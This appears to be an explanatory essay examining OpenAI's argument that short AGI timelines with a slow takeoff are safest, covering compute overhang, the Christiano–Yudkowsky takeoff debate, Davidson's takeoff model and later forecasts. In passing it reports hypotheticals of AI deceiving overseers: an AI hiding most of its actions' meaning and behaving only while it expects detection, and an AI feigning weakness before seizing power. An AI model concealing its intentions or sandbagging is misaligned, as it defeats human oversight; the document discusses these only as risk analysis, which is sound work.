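# OpenAI's argument that short timelines and a slow takeoff are the safest path to AGI

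## What OpenAI claimed, and the premises behind it

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, says its mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on February 24, 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out how the company meant to pursue this mission. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the world would be safer if AGI came soon, provided that the change following it was slow, and that an early arrival made a slow change more likely.

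Altman made the claim in a footnote to a sentence arguing that society cannot stop AGI development forever and so has to "figure out how to get it right". He first listed some pieces of luck, among them that AGI seems to need so much computing power that the world will know who is building it. He then sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff after it is slow or fast, and named "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" as "the safest quadrant". He gave his reasons in one sentence: shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination" and probably bring a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang", and a slower takeoff leaves more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

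"Many of us" is weaker than a company position, but Altman said much the same in interviews. In January 2023 he told the journalist Connie Loizos that a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest world, and the one he most hoped for and expected, according to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. In March he went through the matrix again with the podcaster Lex Fridman. In the excerpts in *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?*, he calls it "the most likely good world" and says OpenAI had optimized itself to have the most impact there. This is a slightly different claim, because a company can sensibly prepare for the most likely good world without believing that its own speed helps bring that world about. But Altman also spoke of trying to push for it, so the footnote describes a strategy as well as a hope.

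### The four futures

A timeline is the time left until AGI exists. Altman uses "takeoff" to mean the transition from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. He did not give a number of years for either.

If AGI comes soon and takeoff is slow, the first general systems will come from roughly today's companies and chips, and engineers will have a long time to study each generation before they build anything far beyond human ability. If AGI comes soon and takeoff is fast, there is little time either before or after AGI arrives, while a late AGI with a slow takeoff leaves plenty of both. If AGI comes late and takeoff is fast, the world has decades to think about AGI in general but almost no time with the particular systems that turn out to be dangerous. Altman seems to have had something like this last case in mind when he told Fridman how frightening it would be to have "nothing, nothing,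 nothing" and then a very powerful AGI all at once. He added that a slow takeoff is hard to get on long timelines.

Progress is continuous if capability keeps to its earlier trend and discontinuous if it jumps above it. A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. Altman spoke only of slow takeoff. In the fullest reconstruction of his argument, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz (2023) add "continuous" because they think that version is the strongest and probably the one he meant.

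### Three clocks for takeoff

People who argue about takeoff often measure different periods. Altman counts takeoff from the first AGI. Nick Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* defined it in nearly the same way, as the period from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who reviewed a draft of Altman's text, measures takeoff speed by world output. By his definition, which AI Impacts quotes, takeoff is slow if world output finishes doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Takeoff measured this way can start well before anyone has built AGI.

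Tom Davidson uses a third, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends at 100%. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. Davidson's takeoff therefore ends at about the point where Altman's begins. Davidson's best guess is that his takeoff will last three years and that getting from AGI to superintelligence will then take less than a year. The same forecast is thus a three-year takeoff by Davidson's definition and a takeoff of less than a year by Altman's.

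The output test can also give a result that doesn't match how the technology developed. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes AI improving gradually while it remains a small part of the economy until very late. A reply beneath that post gives a simple model in which AI replaces human work perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in a single year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, which raises the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 1, and the total went from about 1 to 2. The four-year doubling comes just before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

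If AI output grows fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling of the economy starts when AI output is only a third of human output. The economy has grown by only about a third in the preceding four years, so takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output has followed a smooth curve and AI may have been visibly improving for a decade.

### The argument in four premises

Hadshar and Lintz neither worked at OpenAI nor had contact with its leaders, and neither of them fully accepted the argument. They wanted to state it so that Altman would recognize it as his own. With Altman's two reasons for wanting AGI soon kept apart, it runs like this:

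1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one.
2. Short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely, because they leave less compute overhang.
3. Short timelines make it easier for AI developers to coordinate.
4. A month during takeoff is worth more for safety than a month before it.

The case for a slow takeoff is mostly that governments and the public need time to respond to each new ability, and that developers are more likely to cooperate once the danger is obvious. A continuous takeoff has a separate advantage, because a sudden jump in capability could outpace existing safety methods and rules. Continuity also matters for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, if developers use each generation of models to help align the next. That method works only if the next model isn't too far ahead, so Hadshar and Lintz prefer a continuous takeoff even when it is fairly fast.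 One drawback they name is that a slow takeoff gives more actors time to get powerful models.

OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment follows from the same reasoning. It releases successively stronger systems so that everyone learns from each, which Altman's text presents as a way to have fewer "one shot to get it right" situations. Commentary on the Fridman excerpts challenges this, asking why OpenAI didn't wait two or three years between ChatGPT and GPT-4 if it wanted to give the world time to adapt.

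The overhang premise is harder to define. Roughly, a compute overhang is computing power that exists or could quickly be bought but isn't yet used for AI, so capability could jump once someone uses it. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* explains Altman's reasoning that the longer AGI takes, the cheaper and more plentiful chips become, and the more of them the first AGI's developers can use to enlarge or improve it. On this reasoning, if AGI arrives while its training strains economic and technical limits, the shortage of chips limits its successors. Hadshar and Lintz add that supply might jump later because of new computing technology, a rush of capital, or the end of a moratorium on large training runs. They call the premise plausible but note that it might fail if the race between developers intensifies.

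But the term has several meanings, and the premise does not hold under all of them. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the older idea, in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software is developed, so the first such system is soon one of a great many. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that friends gave different answers when asked what the phrase meant, and proposes that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

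A reply there distinguishes an overhang after AGI from one before it. The overhang after AGI is how much more intelligence a better design could get from the same computing power that trained the first one. The reply treats it as fairly straightforward that short timelines shrink this overhang, and suggests that Altman may have meant this kind, though he did not say which he meant. There is an overhang before AGI if someone could find a workable algorithm while training runs are still well below the largest attainable size. Very short timelines are themselves a case of this second kind, because an AGI built next year with today's methods would arrive with a lot of money still unspent and many chips still doing other work.

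Better algorithms complicate this further, because they act like extra chips. Davidson counts both as effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. For example, one unit of training compute with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. A reserve of effective compute could therefore build up during a delay even if the chip supply stayed fixed.

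The coordination premise rests on the state of the industry in 2023. The few leading developers were all Western, and most acknowledged that AI carries serious risks. Training took so much computing power that outsiders could tell who was doing it. Hadshar and Lintz expected these conditions to weaken over time as commercial rewards grew, more companies caught up or split off, and Chinese developers reached the front. They allowed that later developers might be more cautious if understanding of the risks spread widely enough. In Altman's sentence, coordination is a separate benefit from slow takeoff. Hadshar and Lintz also treat it as a cause of slow takeoff, since developers who can coordinate can agree to go more slowly.

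The argument depends on the fourth premise because speeding up work on AGI means losing months before takeoff, and the world must gain something in return. During takeoff, safety researchers could run experiments on very powerful systems, whereas earlier they can only guess what such systems will be like. Regulators mostly respond to things that have already appeared, and people learn to live with AI by using it.

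So trading earlier months for later ones can be worthwhile even if it gains fewer months than it loses. One commenter on the reconstruction guessed that a pause would gain six months at the current level of AI and lose three at a later, more advanced one. On those figures, the pause does harm only if a later month is worth more than twice an earlier one. Another commenter guessed that a later month is worth ten times as much for alignment research. Whether a pause does harm depends on these guesses.

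### Everything rests on the link

Of the four combinations of short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoff, long timelines with a slow takeoff looks safest. Hadshar and Lintz, the most careful defenders of Altman's footnote, agree, because if takeoff is equally slow either way, long timelines give the same time during takeoff and more time before it. Their reasoning implies that the footnote is wrong as a ranking of the four. They instead argue that a world that reaches AGI late will probably not get a slow takeoff.

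For early AGI to be safer, it has to make a slow takeoff a good deal more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a good outcome after a slow takeoff is 70% if AGI comes soon and 80% if it comes late, and that after a fast takeoff the chances are 20% and 30%. Early AGI is then safer only if it raises the chance of a slow takeoff by more than 20 percentage points. If that chance is 40% with late AGI, it must be above 60% with early AGI.

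Some people think shorter timelines would make takeoff faster, not slower. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares several scenarios and judges that takeoff, counted from the point where AI research is automated, would probably be slower if that point came around 2045 than if it came soon. A commenter on the reconstruction also suggested that a slow takeoff may itself shorten timelines, because tools like GPT-4 speed up AI research before AGI exists. If that is why short timelines and slow takeoffs go together, hurrying to build AGI would not slow the takeoff.

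Altman expected the last part of the transition to go "pretty quickly", even if it began gradually. This is a problem for the plan to trade early months for late ones, because there would be the least time to study the most powerful systems. OpenAI's answer was that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". The plan therefore needs both a small overhang and competitors who deliberately hold back near the end, when they have the most to gain.

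One commenter objected to Hadshar and Lintz that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that OpenAI can hasten AGI somewhat but cannot simply decide what happens next. Someone who replied granted that no one can straightforwardly choose a slow takeoff.

Another reply used an expected-value calculation over two hypothetical, equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast whatever anyone does and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they do not. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it.

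On these numbers, acceleration is the better bet even if the second world is only about 2% likely. But the numbers are very generous to acceleration. If holding back gave a 20% chance of survival in the first world instead of 1%, the second world would have to be about 31% likely. The jump from 5% to 50% is also an assumption that hurrying makes the world much safer wherever overhangs matter, which is most of what the argument was supposed to establish.

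## Is a slow takeoff likely, and would it be safer? Christiano and Yudkowsky

Altman's case for hurrying assumes that takeoff can be slow and that people would use the extra time well. Others debated both points long before he wrote his footnote. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades, as industrialization had, while Yudkowsky expected a leap to superintelligence that would take between a few hours and a few years. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section, and the two then argued about it in an online chat.

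### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

Christiano argues that because a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, someone will train a slightly weaker AI before anyone trains an extremely powerful one. He also argues that the weaker AI would have nearly the same effect on economic growth and military strength. If he is right on both points, extremely powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

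The profit motive supports the case for a slow takeoff. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that money would probably have bought an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, along with six months of enormous profits. Investors therefore have good reason to fund the earlier system.

Christiano expects world output to double over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it ever doubles in a single year. By Alexander's figure, world output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year.

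History mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same ratio to estimates of world output going back to prehistory. It checked whether, each time output first doubled within a given period, it had already doubled over a longer one, up to four times as long. Even the Industrial Revolution counts as slow by this test. There were two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC, the earlier of which coincides with the beginning of farming. Christiano distrusts figures that old, but an AI takeoff that failed his test would be the first such event in about five thousand years.

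Christiano was still far from certain that takeoff would be slow. In a later discussion he put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his test, at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expects at 10% to 20%. Citing him for the view that takeoff will be slow without mentioning the 30% would overstate his confidence.

Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule, and the difference between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against him. Chimps have most of what makes up a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. If the last AI before AGI resembles a chimp, it will be nearly useless, and the change will be abrupt. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimps for doing science or building tools, so a small change could add a great deal all at once. By contrast, he says, AI companies are trying to make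 useful systems from the start and will take any easy improvement as soon as they find it. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump when it opened one, but few companies would overlook something so obvious.

Yudkowsky replied that the human case is still informative despite this explanation. Evolution selected our ancestors for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear plants. So for some mind designs, a small change brings very general ability, and AI researchers could stumble on one. This shows that a jump is possible, but not how likely it is when thousands of people are searching on purpose. Alexander came away thinking that the comparison deserves little weight.

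### Smooth curves and sudden ends

Yudkowsky accepts that extremely powerful AI will have forerunners, but doubts that they will come years ahead or do very much. The forerunner of the first nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago, was the same pile of material an hour earlier, when it could almost sustain a chain reaction. The physics is continuous, but a small change in how many new neutrons each neutron leads to, on average, can determine whether the reaction sustains itself. If the number is 0.999, the reaction dies out, but if it is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, a single neutron turns into about 22,000 after ten thousand generations.

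Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI may work the same way. A system that is mediocre at the job might come a month, or even an hour, before one that is great at it. Christiano looks at the pace of the whole field. He said that at some point AI will make people and AI together twice as productive at AI research. The next doubling of the pace might then take six months, and the one after that three.

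If the doubling times kept halving, all the remaining doublings would fit into a year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on adds up to 12 months. Limits such as the supply of chips would stop the halving at some point, but Christiano's slow takeoff can still end very fast. He and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about the years before that fast ending. Altman counts takeoff from the first AGI, which may come near the end of Christiano's takeoff, so a reader could agree with Christiano completely and still expect Altman's takeoff to be over within months.

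Yudkowsky also expects the economy to give little warning. He points out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the wait is bureaucracy. An AI that could build houses would run into the same laws that stop people from building them now, but regulation would not stop a superintelligence from seizing power. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend, growing by perhaps 5% a year, until everyone suddenly dies. Alexander adds that Yudkowsky also worries that an AI that needed another year to build a decisive weapon might pretend to be weaker in the meantime, which would make growth look disappointing just before the jump.

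Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to graph slow and fast takeoffs. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, which suggests two curves that reach superintelligence on the same date, with the slow one starting to climb earlier. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too. On his graph, the slow curve starts rising shortly before the fast one peaks and reaches the top long after it.

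The choice of graph affects Altman's argument. If the date of superintelligence is fixed, reaching AGI earlier makes takeoff slower, because it leaves more time between the two. But nobody knows that date, and hurrying to build AGI might bring it forward too. Altman therefore needs a separate reason to think an earlier start would make takeoff slower.

### What can people learn from weaker systems?

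Besides giving governments time to respond, a slow takeoff would let researchers test AI slightly below human level. In a fast takeoff, they would have to work out all the theory in advance, without testing it on a real system. Alexander notes that a fast takeoff would have one advantage, because whoever built the first such AI would control what happened next and could do everything right without lobbying anyone. A slow takeoff would leave the outcome to the usual messy competition among companies and states. But a fast takeoff is better only if that one developer is wise and also gets the technical work right on the first attempt, which would be difficult.

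Yudkowsky doubts that people would use the time a slow takeoff gave them. Christiano expected that everyone would already be alarmed when very powerful AI appeared. Yudkowsky replied that Covid came in fairly predictable waves, and rich countries that had got their own vaccines still didn't rush to build more factories.

Yudkowsky's deeper, technical objection, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, is that scientists normally get as many attempts as they need, but alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system with a dangerous level of intelligence. He argues that people are not on course to solve the problem in time, not that it is impossible in principle.

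Yudkowsky argues that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. In 2021 he imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would expect to get caught if it did anything wrong, so it would behave, and the operators would be pleased with it. A slightly stronger AI, certain that it could hide everything, would not have that reason to behave. Good results with the first AI would be almost no evidence about the second, even if the two came only hours apart.

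This threatens the fourth premise, that later months are worth more for safety, because on Yudkowsky's view much of what researchers learned during takeoff could be falsely reassuring. The experiments would still have value, though, because an AI that can hide most but not all of its actions is the best subject for research on detecting concealment, and nobody can study it before it exists.

The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that developers don't have to take the last step alone, because each generation of AI can help align the next. OpenAI built its policy around a version of this reply. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

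On the old view, OpenAI had to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution as practice for the arrival of AGI, and it says this is why it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019. On the new view, OpenAI makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI published the statement in March 2025, and its former policy lead Miles Brundage promptly accused it of rewriting the history of GPT-2's release, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*.

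OpenAI's statement is more cautious in its details than its slogan suggests. OpenAI warns against assuming that current training methods will produce aligned systems by default, and accepts that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones. That is much of Yudkowsky's point. OpenAI also believes that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence, but says this is "not yet proven".

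MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* is part of a series whose writers speak for themselves and not for the institute. The writer first objects to the word "continuous", since continuous progress can still be very fast. The writer argues that OpenAI seems to want the word to mean slow and gradual, even though it predicts rapid change. OpenAI expects AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and thinks the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. If so, being able to see the change coming does not make it manageable.

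This criticism is right about what the word means. Developers who want to learn from each system need small steps and enough time at each one, and continuity gives them only the small steps. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, makes the related point that anyone who waits for visible effects before responding to exponential growth will respond too late.

The MIRI writer's other main objection is to having AI do the alignment work. An AI able to solve alignment may already be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows which ability comes first or how far apart they are. Nobody knows how to build an AI that will reliably try to solve alignment, either. The response also quotes OpenAI's earlier admission that its techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

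OpenAI's best answer is that the AI helper only has to be good enough to make the next, slightly better system safe, which doesn't require superintelligence. Whether this works depends on how large the steps between systems are and whether mistakes shrink or accumulate from one generation to the next. Neither Christiano's economic argument nor Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds can settle whether it will work.

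### How the forecasts have done

In 2023 Christiano suggested using AI revenue to judge which side was more likely to be right before the dispute was settled. He said a slow takeoff requires general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, while a fast takeoff could begin when they earn anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion. That range spans six factors of ten. If a fast takeoff is equally likely to begin in each, every tenfold rise in revenue without a takeoff rules out a sixth of the fast possibilities. He guessed that large general models would earn about $1 billion in 2023. Reaching that level without a takeoff would rule out a third of the fast possibilities and raise the odds of a slow takeoff relative to a fast one by half. He thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion two or three years later, if not sooner.

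Revenue has grown much faster than that. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). That is more in three months than Christiano had tentatively projected for the whole field in a year. At that rate, $68 billion a year, his method multiplies the initial odds of a slow takeoff over a fast one by about 2.8, which would lower his 30% chance of a fast takeoff to about 13%.

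But a believer in fast takeoff pointed out a weakness in the method to him at the time. The theory that AGI will arrive suddenly doesn't predict how well lesser products will sell, just as conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and computers had been doing some of it since the 1990s, so nobody should have expected AI revenue to level off below $1 billion. Christiano replied that anyone who thinks weaker AI will not transform the world has to expect its revenue to level off somewhere, and should say where.

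Both have a point. The first few factors of ten were never in much doubt, so 2.8 favors Christiano too much, but each further one will be harder for the other side to dismiss. Revenue that rises twelvefold in a year also suggests that AI is improving quickly, and if AGI comes soon, there may be no time for a slow takeoff.

A second forecast favored Yudkowsky. The two gave odds on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. To count, the AI had to exist before that year's contest. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Neither man had thought this likely, but Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability, so the result favors him by only about two to one. It is also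 stronger evidence about the speed of progress in mathematics than about takeoff, since progress can be faster than expected and still follow a steady trend.

The output test has no result yet, but little time is left for takeoff to count as slow. Suppose AI first doubles the world economy in a single year beginning at the end of 2030. For takeoff to count as slow, output would have to grow by an average of 19% a year from now until then. If it grew by 3% in each of the next two years, it would need to grow by about 37% in each of the two after that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, expects takeoff to be fast by Christiano's definition because, if superintelligence is only a few years off, weaker AI won't have time to spread through the economy and double it first. Very short timelines therefore nearly rule out a slow takeoff on the best-known definition, which is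 awkward for Altman, who favors combining short timelines with a slow takeoff.

Kokotajlo also thinks that output is the wrong thing to measure, because safety depends on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come well before growth speeds up. He compares it to European colonization. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. An AI might likewise need much less time to neutralize its opponents than businesses need to reorganize around a new technology.

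Christiano was not persuaded, because he expects AI products to have development cycles short enough for companies to deploy them and raise economic growth before much better versions exist. Kokotajlo would judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as how many groups have powerful AI, whether smaller failures provide warning, and whether the people in charge understand the danger. These conditions are harder to measure than economic output, but they are closer to what Altman hoped a slow takeoff would provide.

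## Would AGI sooner mean a slower takeoff? The compute overhang premise

Altman expected takeoff to be slower if AGI came early, because less spare computing power would have built up by then. That is true of one kind of spare computing power, but hurrying leaves more of another.

If all work toward AGI stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, and the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years, it would double four times. The first training run after the halt could then be 16 times larger than the last one before it, at the same cost. If AGI instead came early, when the largest training run used 1% of the world's AI chips, developers could in principle make the next run 100 times larger without anyone producing another chip.

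Both cases are illustrations, but the first uses a realistic rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips' performance per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years.

A halt is worse than either case alone, because when it ended developers could still get a hundredfold increase by reallocating chips, on top of the sixteenfold gain. If AGI instead comes late because it is hard to build, developers would spend the extra decade enlarging their training runs and might have few chips left to reallocate. Altman's footnote doesn't distinguish a delay caused by a halt from one caused by technical difficulty.

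It is also uncertain whether developers would catch up after a halt. *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. Progress might jump to where it would have been without the halt, or it might resume at its old pace, so that a five-year halt delays everything by five years. The writer expects something in between.

Undiscovered improvements in algorithms could also make takeoff faster. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander guesses at the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy and gives a stronger argument than the footnote does. In his version, if researchers work hard now, they will find most of the easy improvements, and after that only bigger computers, which are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide, will make AI much smarter. If researchers do little, the first AI that is somewhat smarter than people could find the easy improvements itself and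 become far smarter on the same machines before anyone noticed.

Alexander doubts that giving up time now gains time later. His version of the argument also doesn't settle how many easy improvements will remain when such an AI arrives, because the research that uses them up also brings the AI closer.

### Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy puts numbers on much of this. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone try other assumptions. The effective compute in the largest training run is a product of three factors:

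effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Spending on the largest training run can grow because the world buys more chips or because that run gets a larger share of them. Davidson guessed that world spending on chips would double only every three years or so, since chip factories take time to build. But once investors grasped what AI was worth, developers could triple the largest run's share every year until it reached a ceiling. In 2023 he thought the share could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 it would have room to grow only by a factor of 10 to 100.

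Davidson defines takeoff as running from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. His best guess is that training the second takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is thin. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more steps of that size might cross the gap, which would put it at about 100,000 times. Comparing brain size with IQ among humans suggests a gap closer to 100 times.

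He estimates that human investment alone would increase effective compute about fivefold a year while the share of chips was rising and 2.5-fold a year afterward, so crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take around eight years. A more careful simulation raises this to 12 years, but including AI's help with research and the wider economy lowers it to five.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same speedup. If the distance from AI that does nothing to AI that does everything is 1, and the field covers it at a steady speed of 1 without AI's help, the last 80% takes 0.8 units of time. If AI's help makes the speed 1/x when a fraction x of the distance remains, the last 80% takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times faster.

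The easier AGI is to build, the faster this takeoff tends to be, for two reasons. First, the gap cannot be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI. If AGI needs only 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, and today's AI can't yet do 20% of tasks, then the gap is less than 1,000-fold. Second, if AGI is easy to build, takeoff starts while the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap just by using a larger share of those chips.

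Davidson ran the model thousands of times with different assumptions, first with a median training requirement of about 10³⁶ operations, using 2020 algorithms, and then with a median of about 10³¹. The takeoff figures cover only the runs that reached full automation by 2100.

| Median requirement | Median year of full automation | Median takeoff | Fastest 10% of takeoffs | Slowest 10% of takeoffs |
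|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ operations | 2043 | 2.9 years | under 0.8 years | over 12.5 years |
| 10³¹ operations | 2034 | 1.7 years | under 0.5 years | over 6.1 years |

Making AGI 100,000 times easier brings it forward by about ten years and cuts more than a year off the typical takeoff. Long takeoffs shorten the most, because takeoff is unlikely to last decades if AGI is within reach and weaker AI is already attracting trillions of dollars. None of this depends on a sudden jump. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a 15% chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year even if progress is continuous.

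### Why the same model also links gradual takeoff to early AGI

If AGI's difficulty is fixed, Davidson's model gives the opposite result, with a more gradual takeoff bringing AGI sooner. To see how both can be true, suppose the effective compute of the largest run grows tenfold every two years until AI can do 20% of tasks, and tenfold every year after that because AI is helping.

| World | Growth needed to reach AGI | Part of it during takeoff | Takeoff starts | Takeoff lasts | AGI arrives |
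|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard AGI, wide gap | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | year 12 | 4 years | year 16 |
| Hard AGI, narrow gap | 10¹⁰ | 10² | year 16 | 2 years | year 18 |
| Easy AGI, narrow gap | 10⁵ | 10² | year 6 | 2 years | year 8 |

Of the two worlds where AGI is hard to build, the one with a wide gap between useful AI and AGI has a slower takeoff and reaches AGI earlier, because useful AI appears sooner and has longer to speed up research. But AGI comes earliest in the world where it is easy to build, and takeoff there is fast. Someone who learns only that AGI is coming soon should therefore suspect that it is easy to build and expect a faster takeoff.

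OpenAI can't change how hard AGI is, so to support its strategy it needs to show that hurrying helps at a fixed level of difficulty. The comparison between the first two worlds doesn't show this, because the technology determines the width of the gap. If developers doubled the speed of growth before takeoff in the first world, takeoff would start in year 6 instead of year 12 and still last four years, so the world would lose six years of preparation and gain nothing in return.

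Hurrying can lengthen takeoff only if it uses up something that would otherwise make takeoff faster. The best candidate is the room for the largest training run to take a bigger share of the world's chips. At Davidson's rough speeds, leaving out AI's own help, a 10,000-fold gap takes ten years to cross if that share is already at its maximum, but just under six if it can keep rising throughout. So hurrying could slow takeoff if it put more of the existing chips to use before takeoff began. Finding better algorithms early would not have this effect, since AGI would then arrive with more chips still to spare.

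Newer forecasts differ on whether shorter timelines mean a slower takeoff. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues released a model of AI taking over AI research, and in their simulations shorter timelines tend to go with faster takeoffs. They measured how quickly AI's research speedup doubles once AI does all the research, counting only improvements in its judgment about what to try. Each doubling takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reach superhuman coding in 2027. Some of the assumptions that make AI speed up research early also make it speed up research later.

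But Kokotajlo isn't sure the model is right about this. He suspects a late takeoff would be extremely fast, because so much computing power would have piled up and the first methods that worked would use it inefficiently. Altman makes a similar argument, while Forethought expects the opposite.

### After AGI, fewer chips would mean fewer copies

Altman's reasoning is stronger for the period after AGI, which he calls takeoff. Davidson guesses that an AGI would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second to run. If training it takes 10³⁶ operations over about four months, or 10⁷ seconds, the same chips could then run ten trillion copies, which matches Davidson's estimate. They could run 100 million copies if training takes only 10³¹ operations, and 100,000 if it takes 10²⁸.

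Davidson thinks that below about 10²⁸ there might be too few copies of the AGI to speed up research much, because tens of thousands of people already work on it. An AGI that came early enough would therefore have been short of chips, as Altman hoped.

That chance has probably passed. Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. With 2020 algorithms, the same result would have taken between 2 × 10²⁷ and 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations, depending on whether software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years or every year. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so the largest have probably passed 10²⁸ on this adjusted measure since then. If AGI needs as little compute to run as Davidson guessed, its developers will be able to run many copies.

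A shortage of chips might not slow AGIs much. Davidson gives about a 65% chance that they would, for a time, improve software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. The need for large experiments, which also take chips, is the main thing that could stop them. Altman's premise is more plausible if researchers, human or artificial, can't learn much without such experiments.

### How much room is left

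Epoch AI's figures allow an estimate of how much a developer could still enlarge a training run by taking chips from other uses. At the end of 2025, the AI chips operating worldwide had the computing power of perhaps 16 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of that power, and the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half.

A single run takes far less than that. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. If the proportion was similar in 2025, those runs used at most about 1.5% of the world's AI computing power, and probably less,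 because OpenAI also needs chips to serve its customers.

Sixteen million H100s running for a year at 30% of their top speed could carry out about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 300 times as many as training Grok 4 took. So the hundredfold room in the opening illustration is about right on paper. It is much smaller in practice because other customers are using those chips, and Davidson expected the largest training run to use only about 10% of the world's AI computing power within a few years of investors recognizing AI's potential. Going from 1% to 10% would still be a tenfold increase.

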